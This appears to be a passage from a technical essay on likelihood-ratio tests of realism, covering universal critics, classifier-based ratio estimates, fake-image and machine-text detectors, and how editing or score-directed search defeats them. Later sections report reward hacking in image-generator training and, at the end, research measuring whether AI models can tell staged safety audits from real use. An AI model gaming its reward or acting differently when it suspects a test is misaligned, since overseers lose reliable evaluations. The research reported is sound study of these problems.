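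The result is limited for real systems because its proof needs a fresh random list for each n, and no single program has to be able to produce all these lists. A real decoder is one fixed program, so it is itself a computable rival. Suppose P needs 10,600 bits for a typical picture, the compressed file has 2,000 bits, and the decoder takes up 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. Each picture then adds about 8,600 bits of evidence for the decoder over P, so after about 9,300 pictures the evidence exceeds the 80 million bits needed to describe the decoder. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a critic that tests directly for a particular family of codes is computable if the codes are.

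### Nobody can calculate the score

The most obvious objection is that no program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, we could write a short program that finds and prints the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would have far fewer than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million, which is a contradiction.

We can still approximate K(x) from above by running every program side by side and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. This record eventually reaches K(x), but *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) shows that there is no guarantee of how fast it does so, and we never know whether a shorter program is still to come.

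This makes the score useful in only one direction. Any short program that prints x, or a compressed file of x, gives a lower bound on the deficiency. But we can't prove that x is realistic, because that would require a lower bound on K(x). According to *Approximations of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), any computable function that never exceeds K is bounded by a constant, so beyond some point no program can certify that a sample is complex.

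An argument that Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable alternative can do as well as every rival, even up to a constant factor. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the alternative is a computable mixture S′. We can build a record by choosing, at each toss, the result to which S′ gives the lower probability. That probability is at most ½, so the likelihood ratio of S′ to the fair coin never exceeds 1. But a fixed program generates the whole record, so a rival that gives the program's output probability 1 has a ratio of 2ⁿ after n tosses.

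Every critic we can build therefore fails to detect some fake, which can be constructed from the critic's own code. This matters most in compression, where a computer searches for an output with a low score. A fraudster with access to a detector could use the same method.

Theis replies that the universal critic is a standard for judging practical scores, much as an exact Bayesian posterior is useful even when we can only approximate it. Hamdi and colleagues reply, about their own theorem, that only the critic would have to calculate K(x), never the compression system. They compare this to security proofs that assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. A system that satisfies the strongest critic also satisfies every weaker one, including a human viewer.

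This defends the theorem well, but a detector that runs on a real computer has to approximate the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) quantifies the resulting loss when the mixture is used to predict the next symbol of a sequence. If the approximate predictor's average log loss is within η bits of the exact mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over all rivals by weight, is at most about 0.7η. For a single rival with weight w, the extra error can be of the order of η/w, which is about 1,000η when w is 1/1,000. A detector that relies on such a predictor would probably work well against common kinds of fake but could fail badly against rare ones.

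### The choice of programming language

The weights depend on the language we write the programs in. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another with an interpreter, so the complexity of x in two languages differs by at most the length of an interpreter, which can be long. We could design a language in which a one-bit command prints the record that starts HTHH. The record's complexity would then be 1 bit and its deficiency 19 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 524,000. Sterkenburg points out that for any given sequence, the complexity in two languages can differ by any amount.

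*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) answers that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen a short sequence by putting our existing knowledge, even all of science, in front of it. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that supporters can't combine this answer with their answer to the computability problem. Different languages agree in the long run only for the exact mixture, which no computable approximation matches in the long run. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls finding a "natural" universal machine the field's most important open problem.

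The objection is weaker against a test of realism than against a theory of prediction. If we fix the language before seeing the sample, S(x)/P(x) is an e-value whichever language we chose, so at most one genuine sample in 1,000 will reach a ratio of 1,000. The choice affects only which fakes we catch and how quickly. Choosing the one-bit language after seeing the record would break the guarantee, just as naming the trick deck after turning over the ace does.

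Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity contributes anything here. The proof that S keeps up with every rival requires only that each rival has a positive weight. Theis likewise calls the choice of weights "not critical for now", and would accept weights proportional to 1/n² for the nth program on the list. The practical advantage of weighting by simplicity is that the critic needs the least data to detect the flaws that are easiest to describe, such as a stuck coin or a blank picture.

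### Too little data

For a single short sample, the constants can be larger than the evidence. Hamdi and colleagues note that universality is meaningful only when there are infinitely many possible samples. No critic can give a record of 20 fair tosses a score above 20 bits, because the record's probability is 2⁻²⁰. A critic that gives every record a score of zero is useless, but it scores at most 20 bits below any other critic, so it counts as universal on such records.

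In the example of students who copy from a textbook, a teacher who names the ten printed records in advance gets 16.7 bits of evidence from a single match. The universal critic has to subtract the length of a description of the ten records, about 200 bits, so its guarantee becomes positive only after about a dozen copied records. When we have a good idea of the rival, it is better to test for it directly.

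P itself can also require a long description. If P is a neural network with millions of parameters, its weight in the mixture is tiny, and S may give genuine photographs a far lower probability than P does. Genuine and fake photographs could then all score well below zero.

We can reduce both problems by giving the programs more input. The tests of Potapov and Kalnishkan take P as an input, along with any other information we choose to supply. P then takes only a few bits to describe, and if we also supply the textbook, so does the alternative that copies from it. But someone has to decide what to supply, which brings back some of the judgement that the universal critic was meant to remove.

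### Flaws that nobody can see

The universal critic also rejects samples that would satisfy any human observer. When a computer simulates a million coin tosses, it usually starts from a short seed and calculates the rest. If the program and its seed take 10,000 bits, the record's deficiency is at least 990,000 bits. Yet the tosses may pass every test a statistician would think of, and nobody without the program could tell them from real ones. Similarly, no viewer would notice the evidence from the 10-megabyte decoder in 9,000 pictures.

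If realism means being a plausible draw from P, the critic's result is correct, because the simulated tosses did not come from a coin. Theis therefore treats a low score as sufficient but not necessary for high perceptual quality.

In the compression model of Hamdi and colleagues, the best file size for long sequences is the same with a critic stricter than any viewer as under the older requirements. No such result covers the searches that image generators run, which would have to use a computable substitute for the critic.

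Theis suggests modelling human viewers by limiting S to a mixture of only the rivals people can detect, but does not say which rivals those are.

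## How is the ratio estimated when neither distribution is known?

To calculate likelihood ratios for coin tosses, we used formulas for P and Q. For photographs we usually have only samples, such as one folder of camera pictures and another of generated ones. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell the two folders apart and calculate the ratio from its output.

### From a classifier to a ratio

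Suppose we mix equal numbers of samples from P and Q and train a classifier to output D(x), the probability that x came from Q. Copies of x from Q and from P appear in the mixture in the proportion Q(x) to P(x), so the correct output is

D(x) = Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

The probability that x came from P is 1 − D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

Q(x)/P(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

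Ordinary training pushes the classifier towards this output. The standard penalty is −ln D(x) for a sample from Q and −ln(1 − D(x)) for a sample from P. For a given x, the average penalty is therefore proportional to −Q(x) ln D(x) − P(x) ln(1 − D(x)), which is lowest when Q(x)/D(x) = P(x)/(1 − D(x)).

For example, suppose we have 10,000 three-toss strings from the fair coin and 10,000 from the inventor who switches 60% of the time. On average, HTH appears 1,250 times among the coin's strings and 1,800 times among the inventor's. The correct output for HTH is therefore 1,800/3,050, or 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by 1 − 0.59 gives 1.44, the ratio we calculated from the formulas.

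With 20,000 strings from the coin, the output falls to 1,800/4,300, or 0.419, and the calculated ratio falls to 0.72. Multiplying the ratio by 2 corrects for the unequal numbers of strings. This correction is the same for every sample, so *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes it in the threshold.

No photograph is likely to appear twice, so a classifier of photographs can't count copies and has to rely on features. A classifier given the number of switches in each record of 20 tosses can learn the exact ratio for the person who switches 70% of the time, because the logarithm of that ratio rises by the same amount with each switch. For the record that starts HTHH, the correct output is 0.953, which gives the same ratio as before, 20.2. If the classifier is given only the number of heads, the best output for the same record is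 0.60 and the ratio is 1.5, because the person writes ten heads only 1.5 times as often as the coin produces them.

### Calibration

Classifiers often rank samples correctly but give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a classifier of three-toss strings outputs 0.9 for two switches, 0.5 for one and 0.2 for none. We can correct these probabilities by running new samples from P and Q through the classifier and counting how often each output comes up for each distribution.

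| Output | Ratio calculated from the output | Share of the coin's strings | Share of the inventor's strings | Calibrated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 25% | 36% | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 25% | 16% | 0.64 |

Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove that comparing how often Q and P produce a given score recovers the exact likelihood ratio if the score always rises, or always falls, as that ratio rises (that is, if it is a strictly monotone function of the ratio). All samples with the same score then have the same ratio, r. Q gives each of them r times the probability that P does, so Q also produces that score r times as often as P does.

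The method was developed for particle physics, where simulators can generate collisions but can't calculate the probability of one. Testing doesn't require the calibration step, because a test based on any strictly increasing function of the ratio rejects the same samples as a test of the same size based on the ratio itself. We need calibration to report the ratio as evidence or to combine it with a base rate.

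If the classifier ranks samples wrongly, calibration can't restore the lost information. Cranmer and colleagues point out that a test using well-calibrated scores is still valid, but less powerful.

An estimated ratio can be checked by weighting each sample from P by its estimated ratio. If the estimate is right, the weighted samples have the distribution Q, and a second classifier can't tell them from real samples of Q. The second classifier might also fail because it is weak, so it helps to check that it can separate the unweighted samples from samples of Q.

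When Q is a mixture, one recommended approach is to train a separate classifier for each component and combine the ratios, so that each classifier has a simpler problem.

### Critics that learn the ratio

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a critic learns to score them higher than real photographs. Training the critic estimates an f-divergence, which measures how far Q is from P by averaging a convex function f of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) over samples from P. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the case f(u) = u ln u.

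For any critic T, Theis gives the lower bound

divergence of Q from P ≥ (average of T over Q) − (average of e^(T−1) over P).

Each x contributes Q(x)T(x) − P(x)e^(T(x)−1) to the right-hand side. This contribution is largest when T(x) = 1 + ln(Q(x)/P(x)), so the best critic is the log likelihood ratio plus 1. With this critic, the two sides are equal.

In the three-toss example the divergence is 0.040 in natural-log units, and the exact ratio gives a bound equal to it. A critic that scores every string 1 gives a bound of 0. The overconfident ratios of 9, 1 and 0.25 give −1.24, so training penalises ratios that are too extreme.

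Other f-divergences have different best critics. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) lists several, including 2(Q/P − 1) and ½ − ½√(P/Q) when the ratio is taken as Q/P. Both increase with the ratio, so by Cranmer and colleagues' result they give the same test.

Training alternates between raising the bound by improving the critic and lowering it by improving the generator. Both steps have to continue because Q is the generator's distribution, so the ratio changes whenever the generator does. Suppose a generator of coin tosses starts by switching 70% of the time. The critic learns to penalise switches, and the generator responds by switching only 30% of the time. The ratio for a record with 15 switches then falls from 20.2 to 0.002. The old critic would still penalise that record, although it is now much more likely to come from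 a real coin than from the generator.

Theis attributes the instability of adversarial training to this dependence on Q. The dependence also makes such a critic less useful to someone with only one suspicious picture, because training a critic takes many samples from Q. The universal critic avoids both problems, but it cannot be computed.

### Guidance as a ratio

Theis finds an approximate likelihood ratio in score distillation sampling, a method for making 3D models from text. The method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model's noise predictions indicate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. The method renders a picture of the 3D object, adds noise to the picture, and adjusts the object to change the picture in that way.

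Taken literally, this looks for the picture with the highest density, which we already know is a poor guide to realism. In practice the method adds classifier-free guidance, which makes one prediction with the caption and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them. With a guidance weight of v, the search minimises

v × ln p(x) − (1 + v) × ln p(x | caption),

where p(x) is the density of x across all captions. Let P be the distribution of images that match the caption, and let Q be the mixture over all captions. The expression is then v × ln(Q(x)/P(x)) − ln P(x). When v is large, the log likelihood ratio dominates, and the alternative is a broad mixture, much as in the universal critic.

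Theis cites two findings from the paper that introduced the method in support. The 3D scenes were blurry without guidance, and very large guidance weights worked best. Both findings fit this interpretation, but they don't isolate the ratio as the cause, since guidance also makes the result match its caption more closely. A direct test would be to change the mixture and check whether the flaws change with it. Theis suggests that designing the mixture more deliberately could fix the method's tendency to produce oversaturated images.

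A one-dimensional example suggests where the oversaturation might come from. Let P and Q be bell curves, P with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and Q with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The ratio Q/P is lowest at 1.33, which is farther from Q's mean than P's mean is. Minimising the ratio thus exaggerates whatever distinguishes P from the mixture.

### When P and Q barely overlap

A classifier can separate P from Q almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem and found that it usually appears once the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats. At 20 nats, a typical sample is about 500 million times as probable under the distribution it came from as under the other.

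Their simplest example uses two bell curves centred on 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. Even with 10,000 samples from each and only one parameter to fit, the estimate was far from the truth. Comparing the two densities near 0 requires samples from the wide curve there, but the expected number within five millionths of 0 is only 0.04. Collecting more data is inefficient, because the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

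This matters little if we only want to tell samples from these two distributions apart. But an output of 0.9999 could stand for a ratio of ten thousand or of ten billion, so we can't report it as evidence. The classifier's output is also mostly a guess in the region between the two distributions, where a new kind of sample may fall.

Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate distributions by blending samples from P with samples from Q in changing proportions. They train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, which is harder to separate, and multiply the ratios:

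Q/P = (Q/R₁) × (R₁/R₂) × (R₂/P).

The intermediate distributions R₁ and R₂ cancel. With the same 10,000 samples, the chain almost exactly matched the true ratio for the two bell curves. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that we train each classifier on samples from its own part of the chain but then apply all of them to the same x, which can cause large errors. It instead trains a single classifier on several distributions at once. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch, but it did no harm in their experiments.

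Xu and colleagues avoid large ratios by comparing one distribution with the equal mixture of both. With Q in the numerator, their ratio is Q(x) divided by the average of P(x) and Q(x), which equals 2D(x). It can't exceed 2, so it is easier to estimate, but values of Q(x)/P(x) of a thousand and a million become 1.998 and 1.999998.

They use the result mainly to find where a generator goes wrong, not to test whether it differs from reality. They argue that every generator of complex data is wrong somewhere, so a test with enough data will always reject it. Even good generators of handwritten digits concentrated on certain regions of the data.

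Overlap shrinks as sequences get longer. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average squared ratio grows exponentially with length when the steps are independent. For the coin and the person who switches 70% of the time, this average grows by a factor of 1.16 with each pair of neighbouring tosses. It is about 17 for 20 tosses, so 10,000 weighted samples from the coin are about as useful as 600 real samples from the person. For 201 tosses it is about 8 trillion, and a handful of samples have nearly all the weight. We would then learn very little from the weighting check that Cranmer and colleagues propose.

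### Fakes unlike the training examples

A classifier estimates the ratio for the Q in its training data, and generators change quickly. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Eleven caught fewer than 10% of the fakes. One of them, AIDE, labelled 99.3% of the real photographs correctly but caught 0.1% of the fakes.

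Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was at most 59.2% (random scores would get about 50%). AIDE's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 87.1% after training on 12,660 images from the benchmark. The test images came from the same 26 generators, so the gain comes from having the right Q and is little evidence of how well AIDE would do on images from a new generator.

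*SciFigDetect* (2026) found the same dependence with scientific figures. A detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana was 97.57% accurate on them and 28.40% accurate on figures from a GPT model. When trained on both kinds of figure, the same detector averaged 95.58%.

Other results show that a classifier can learn features that many generators share. The detector in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) was trained on images from a single generator, yet it scored between 95% and 98% on collections of images from the web, where most competitors scored between 46% and 75%.

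High scores on such collections don't guarantee success elsewhere. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 generated or edited images that had circulated publicly, many of them in support of false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. All ten detectors that rely on visual features did worse than on earlier benchmarks, and the share of fakes they caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points. The best detector on the earlier benchmarks fell from an average accuracy of 95% to 61%. All ten also got worse at ranking images by score, so recalibration alone can't repair them.

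Some of these fakes are real photographs with a small edit. In one case, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Nearly every pixel came from a camera, so a classifier trained on fully generated images had little to detect.

General-purpose AI models, which can also use knowledge of events, scored 73% on average, against 58% for the visual detectors. One of them, Kimi-K3, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

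### When both models are wrong

Suppose our model P is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, Q is a fair coin, and genuine records come from a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how a Neyman-Pearson test behaves when both models are wrong. P is slightly closer to the truth than Q, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the paper counts rejecting P as an error. The table shows how often a test with a size of at most 5% makes this error.

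| Tosses | Reject P at or below | Size according to P | Genuine records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 heads | 4.1% | 24% |
| 100 | 67 heads | 4.5% | 70% |
| 400 | 285 heads | 4.9% | Over 99% |

The error rate rises with more data because keeping the stated size near 5% requires moving the cutoff towards 75% heads, while genuine records settle around 65%. The test rejects P for a record with 260 heads in 400 tosses, even though the likelihood ratio favours P over Q by about 4,400 to 1.

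Dennis and colleagues recommend a fixed threshold on the ratio instead. As the data grow, the test then almost always picks the model closer to their source. But a fake from a source that neither model describes passes if it is closer to P, which may be why older detectors missed so many new generated images.

We can correct the false positive rate without changing the model by setting the cutoff from genuine records. For 400 tosses, the cutoff should then be 243 heads or fewer, which rejects about 4% of genuine records and nearly every record from a fair coin. The test's power against fakes from other sources remains unknown.

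Dennis and colleagues also note that this particular problem disappears if we widen the models so that P covers every coin that lands heads at least 75% of the time and Q covers the rest. The true coin then belongs to Q, so rejecting P is correct.

### Adjusting samples to satisfy a score

A score that catches existing fakes can still fail when a computer searches for samples with a realistic score, even if the score is the exact likelihood ratio. If we search for the record of 20 tosses with the lowest likelihood ratio of the 70% switcher to the fair coin, we get 20 identical tosses, the record that earlier favoured the fair coin by about 16,000 to 1. The lemma doesn't apply here, because a sample found by a search comes from neither P nor Q.

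We can rule out that answer by adding to the alternative, with equal weight, a person who switches 30% of the time. The lowest ratio is then 0.21, for records with nine or ten switches, such as HHTTHHTTHHTTHHTTHHTT. We could expand the alternative to cover that pattern too, but the search would then find another pattern, which is why a GAN keeps retraining its critic.

Experiments with image scores show the same weakness, although most of these scores are not likelihood ratios. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) compared automated quality scores with people's choices. After the researchers increased the saturation, sharpness and local contrast of photographs 20 times in a row, 1% of people's votes favoured the edited version over the original, while a score called UCIQE favoured the edited version of every photograph.

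Scores from neural networks matched people's choices more closely on simple edits, but they failed when photographs were altered specifically to raise them. One of these scores, LIQE, rated the raw photograph above the enhancement that people liked best in 2% to 16% of scenes, depending on the collection. The researchers then altered the raw photographs in ten small steps chosen to raise the LIQE score, changing no pixel value by more than 2 parts in 255. LIQE rated the altered raw photograph above the enhancement in every scene.

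Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, found that scores that judge images well do not consistently improve images when used as a training target. Adding an adversarial critic reduced checkerboard patterns and gave more realistic textures, but the features these critics learned were of limited use for judging image quality.

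Developers of image generators meet this problem when they use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn high scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators learned to produce images that scored highly but were unrealistic and full of visible flaws. Combining several scores helped only partly. Adding a small model trained to penalise such flaws made the images look more realistic.

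*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some scores encouraged unrequested, garbled text, so the developers penalized it. To keep the model from becoming too photorealistic, they also compared each image with the original model's image for the same prompt. These penalties work like extra alternative distributions in a mixture, and they cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

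*RealGen* (2025) uses fake-image detectors as the training score. One of them, OmniAID, detected only 31% of the fakes when Yu and colleagues tested it on their collection. A generator could therefore score well on OmniAID while producing images that other methods can recognise as fake.

The same kind of search can also improve a detector. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector as a critic to steer a generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then trains the detector on those images. The improved detector did better on images from generators it had not been trained on.

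## How well does the method work on text and on AI safety tests?

A teacher who suspects that a language model wrote a student's essay faces the same problem as with the coin tosses, except that nobody can write down either distribution exactly. The null hypothesis is that a person wrote the essay, so P is the distribution of human writing. Q is the distribution of text from one language model or a mixture of several. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) apply the lemma to this case in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* and conclude that the best score is Q(x)/P(x).

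If a model is public, we can run it on the essay and compute the probability of each word given the words before it. The product of these probabilities is Q(x). Nobody has a comparable formula for P(x), the probability that a person would write the essay, so detectors differ mainly in what they use in place of P.

### Limiting false accusations

A false positive here is an accusation against a person who did their own work. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, argue that when an accusation has serious consequences, as in cases of academic misconduct, limiting false positives matters more than balancing the two errors. We therefore choose the false positive rate first, say 5%, and find the cutoff from human text:

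1. Collect texts that people certainly wrote, for example before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score each text.
3. Set the lowest cutoff that at most 5% of the texts exceed.

This procedure uses no machine-generated text, so the release of a new language model can change its power but not its false positive rate.

Liang and Li prove a limit on how far the true rate can be from the target. With 1,000 human texts and a target of 5%, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is within 4.4 percentage points of the target. This limit is cautious, and the typical error would be about 0.7 points.

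The cutoff protects only people who write like those in the collection. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that their scores for human texts varied substantially between eight fields, such as medicine, legislation and user reviews. They therefore compare a new text only with human texts from the field the user names. If the user doesn't know the field, they report the largest of the eight fields' p-values. This protects writers in all eight fields, but not someone whose writing is unlike the texts in any of them. Earlier research found that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers.

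### Scores built from one model's probabilities

Some detectors use log Q(x) alone and flag text that has high probability under the model. Leaving out P amounts to assuming that people are equally likely to write any text. But a proverb has high probability under Q and is also common in human writing, so its high score is weak evidence that a model wrote it.

Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the same ratio is also the best score for deciding whether a model was trained on a text. When they ranked methods on this task and on detecting machine-written text, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7. A detector could therefore misclassify a well-known human-written essay as machine-written if it was in a model's training data.

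Fast-DetectGPT compares each word with the words that the model might have written in its place. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and their average, weighted by probability, is −0.80. The detector subtracts this average from the logarithm for the word that the text uses, which gives 0.45 for the first word and −1.50 for the third. It adds up these differences over the text and divides the total by its expected spread. The model's own text scores about zero on average, and human text tends to score lower. Koike and colleagues interpret the average that the detector subtracts as a rough substitute for log P(x).

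Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) measured how much this kind of comparison helps in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*. They set each cutoff to give a 5% false positive rate and averaged the results over three collections of text and three open models. Using the log-probability alone, they detected 63% of machine-generated texts. Subtracting the expected value for each word raised this to 92%.

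### Learning the score from data

Even a comparison with the expected value can mislead. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, imagine a language with only two words, yes and no. If the model uses each word half the time, every message of the same length has the same probability under the model, as with the fair coin, so the score contains no information, however often people say yes. If the model outputs yes 51% of the time and people say it 90% of the time, people use the model's more likely word more often than the model does, so the score wrongly flags human text as machine-written.

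To fix this, they pass each word's log-probability through a curve before adding it to the score. They fit the curve to human text to raise a lower bound on the share of human texts that the detector labels as human. In the two-word language, the curve can only reverse the direction of the score, but with a full vocabulary it can also change how much weight rare words get.

Here Q is a single model. The tests used 500 human passages from each of five collections, including news summaries, stories and reviews. The model continued the opening of each passage, and the researchers always fitted the curve on two collections other than the one they tested. For five open models writing Wikipedia-style text, the average area under the ROC curve (the chance that a machine text scores above a human one) rose from 0.857 with Fast-DetectGPT to 0.886. GPT-4o's probabilities are not public, so the researchers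 used an open model's instead, and the area rose only from 0.957 to 0.959.

AdaDetectGPT sets its cutoff to limit how many machine-written texts it misses. When the model wrote the text, the score approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a cutoff of −1.645 misses about 5% of machine texts. There is no such formula for human text, so this cutoff doesn't limit how many human texts the detector wrongly flags.

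Four of the same researchers built the 2026 detector with the eight fields. Its score for each word can depend on all the words before it. Zhou and colleagues learned this score by training a language model to make the gap between the average human and machine scores as large as possible relative to their spread. Their P is a collection of more than 370,000 human texts. Their Q is a mixture of texts that GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok produced when asked to rewrite, polish, expand or summarise human texts. A person's draft thus counts as machine text once a model has polished it.

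They also tested the detector on RAID, a public benchmark whose machine texts come from other models and include deliberate attempts to evade detection. The table shows the average results for the eight fields alongside the results for 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID.

| Target false positive rate | False positives, own data | Power, own data | False positives, RAID | Power, RAID |
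|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 92% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 97% | 5.0% | 78% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 98% | 12.7% | 91% |

On the new data, the false positive rate stayed near its target except at the 10% level, but the detector's power at the 1% level fell by half. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to the detector's power against current models.

On RAID, the detector flags GPT-4's texts 64 times as often as human texts at the 1% level, but only seven times as often at the 10% level. If one essay in ten is machine-written, 88% of the essays flagged at the 1% level are machine-written, compared with 44% at the 10% level.

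The researchers compared their new detector with others on RAID, using the area under the ROC curve. The new detector scored 0.954, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.862, and AdaDetectGPT scored 0.688. AdaDetectGPT was meant to improve on the simpler Fast-DetectGPT but did worse, apparently because its learned curve did not generalize to the new data.

### Ratios between summaries of a text

We can't calculate P(x) for a whole essay, but we can summarise the essay in numbers and estimate how often human and model writing gives similar numbers. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2026) use a summary much like our count of switches between heads and tails. With a small public model, GPT-2 Large, they measure how surprising each word is and sort the words into a few levels, from predictable to highly surprising. They then count how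 often each level follows each other level.

The counts differ because language models tend to follow a surprising word with a very predictable one. Suppose a model does this 80% of the time and people do it 70% of the time. Each surprising word followed by a very predictable one multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and each one that isn't multiplies it by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If an essay has 50 surprising words and 42 are followed by a very predictable one, the ratio is about 11 in favour of the model.

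The real rates are unknown, so Chen and Khisti estimate them from two references. For several of their collections, these are 300 human passages and 300 continuations that a model wrote from their openings. Their score depends on whether the new text fits better when pooled with the human reference or with the machine reference. They prove that this score equals the logarithm of a generalised likelihood ratio, divided by the length of the text. Their null hypothesis is that a machine wrote the text, so we reverse the score's sign to match Q(x)/P(x). Their detector did better than the others they compared on all three commercial models they tested, and did especially well on GPT-5-Chat.

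Liang and Li represent each text by a language model's internal activity as it processes the text. They average this activity over the network's last layers and the last part of the text, then scale the result so that each text becomes a point on a sphere. They assume that human and machine texts form two equally concentrated clusters on the sphere. Under that assumption, the log likelihood ratio depends only on how much closer the point is to the centre of the machine cluster than to the centre of the human one.

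The two clusters initially overlap, so Liang and Li add a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity in one of its middle layers. They learn these numbers from labelled examples to push the clusters apart. They report that the detector still works well on unfamiliar data and on paraphrased text. No summary of a text allows a more powerful test than the full text, but a summary may be more useful if we can estimate its distribution well and can't do the same for the full text.

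### Edited and mixed text

Students who use a language model may change some of the words afterwards. Li and colleagues prove exactly when such editing makes detection impossible. They assume that each word depends on a fixed number of preceding words, and that an editor replaces a share ε of the words with any words they choose. P is a class of human writers, and Q is one language model.

Detection is impossible if the class contains a writer who, in every context, uses every word at least 1 − ε times as often as the model does. The editor can then add the words that the model underuses until the edited text has exactly that writer's distribution. However long the text is, the false positive rate and miss rate of any test add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing. If no such writer exists, some tests have false positive and miss rates that both approach zero as the text gets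 longer.

In the coin example, the inventor switches 70% of the time, 1.4 times as often as a fair coin, so the critical share is 1 − 1/1.4, or 2/7. If an editor replaces two tosses in seven with a repeat of the toss before, the switching rate falls to 5/7 × 70%, or 50%, and nobody can tell the record from a fair coin's. If the editor replaces only one toss in five, the rate cannot fall below 56%, so the record is still detectable in principle. But with a size of 1%, catching 95% of such records takes about 1,100 tosses, compared with about 100 for unedited records.

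For real text, the critical share could be high. If in some context a model uses a word ten times as often as any person does, the editor has to replace at least 90% of the words to make detection impossible. But a broader class of human writers makes the condition easier to meet, since a single matching writer is enough. If someone already writes exactly like the model, detection is impossible even with no editing.

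Existing detectors can lose most of their power with far less editing than that. Li and colleagues replaced 20% of each machine-written text with human passages at random places, and again set the cutoffs for a 5% false positive rate.

| Score | Power, unedited | Power, 20% replaced | The same, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability alone | 63% | 9% | 17% |
| Average rank of each word among the model's predictions | 71% | 0.1% | 22% |
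| Log-probability minus its expected value | 92% | 62% | 85% |
| Binoculars, which compares two models | 92% | 59% | 86% |

The scores fall so far because a few human words can outweigh all the others. Suppose 195 machine words add 0.1 each to the score and five inserted human words subtract 5 each. The total is 19.5 − 25 = −5.5, so the text looks human. Huber used clipping to protect likelihood ratio tests from small errors in P and Q. Here it sets a floor for each word's score. With a floor of −1, the total is 19.5 − 5 = 14.5.

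The floor also removes some real evidence that a person wrote a text, and it lowered the power on unedited text for five of the seven detectors in the study. On RAID, the gains were much smaller for some detectors. After a program paraphrased the machine texts, Binoculars caught 81% of them with or without clipping.

### Real use or a staged test?

AI developers have a similar detection problem, but they want the detector to fail. When a model reads a safety-test transcript, the null hypothesis is that the transcript comes from real use, so P is the distribution of real conversations and Q is the distribution of staged ones.

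Ahlqvist and colleagues studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, stages a scenario for another. The auditor writes the user's messages and invents the results of any tools the tested model uses. To measure realism, the researchers show a second copy of the tested model two transcripts, one staged and one real. They tell this judge that one is a test and ask it to rank the two by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the staged transcript as more realistic.

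Of the 40 real transcripts, 20 come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In ten of these the user tries to misuse the model, and in the other ten the user is in an unusual or vulnerable situation. These subjects make it harder to pick out the test by its subject alone. AI safety research fellows donated the other 20, which are sessions with the coding agent Claude Code.

With ordinary Petri audits, the win rate was 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

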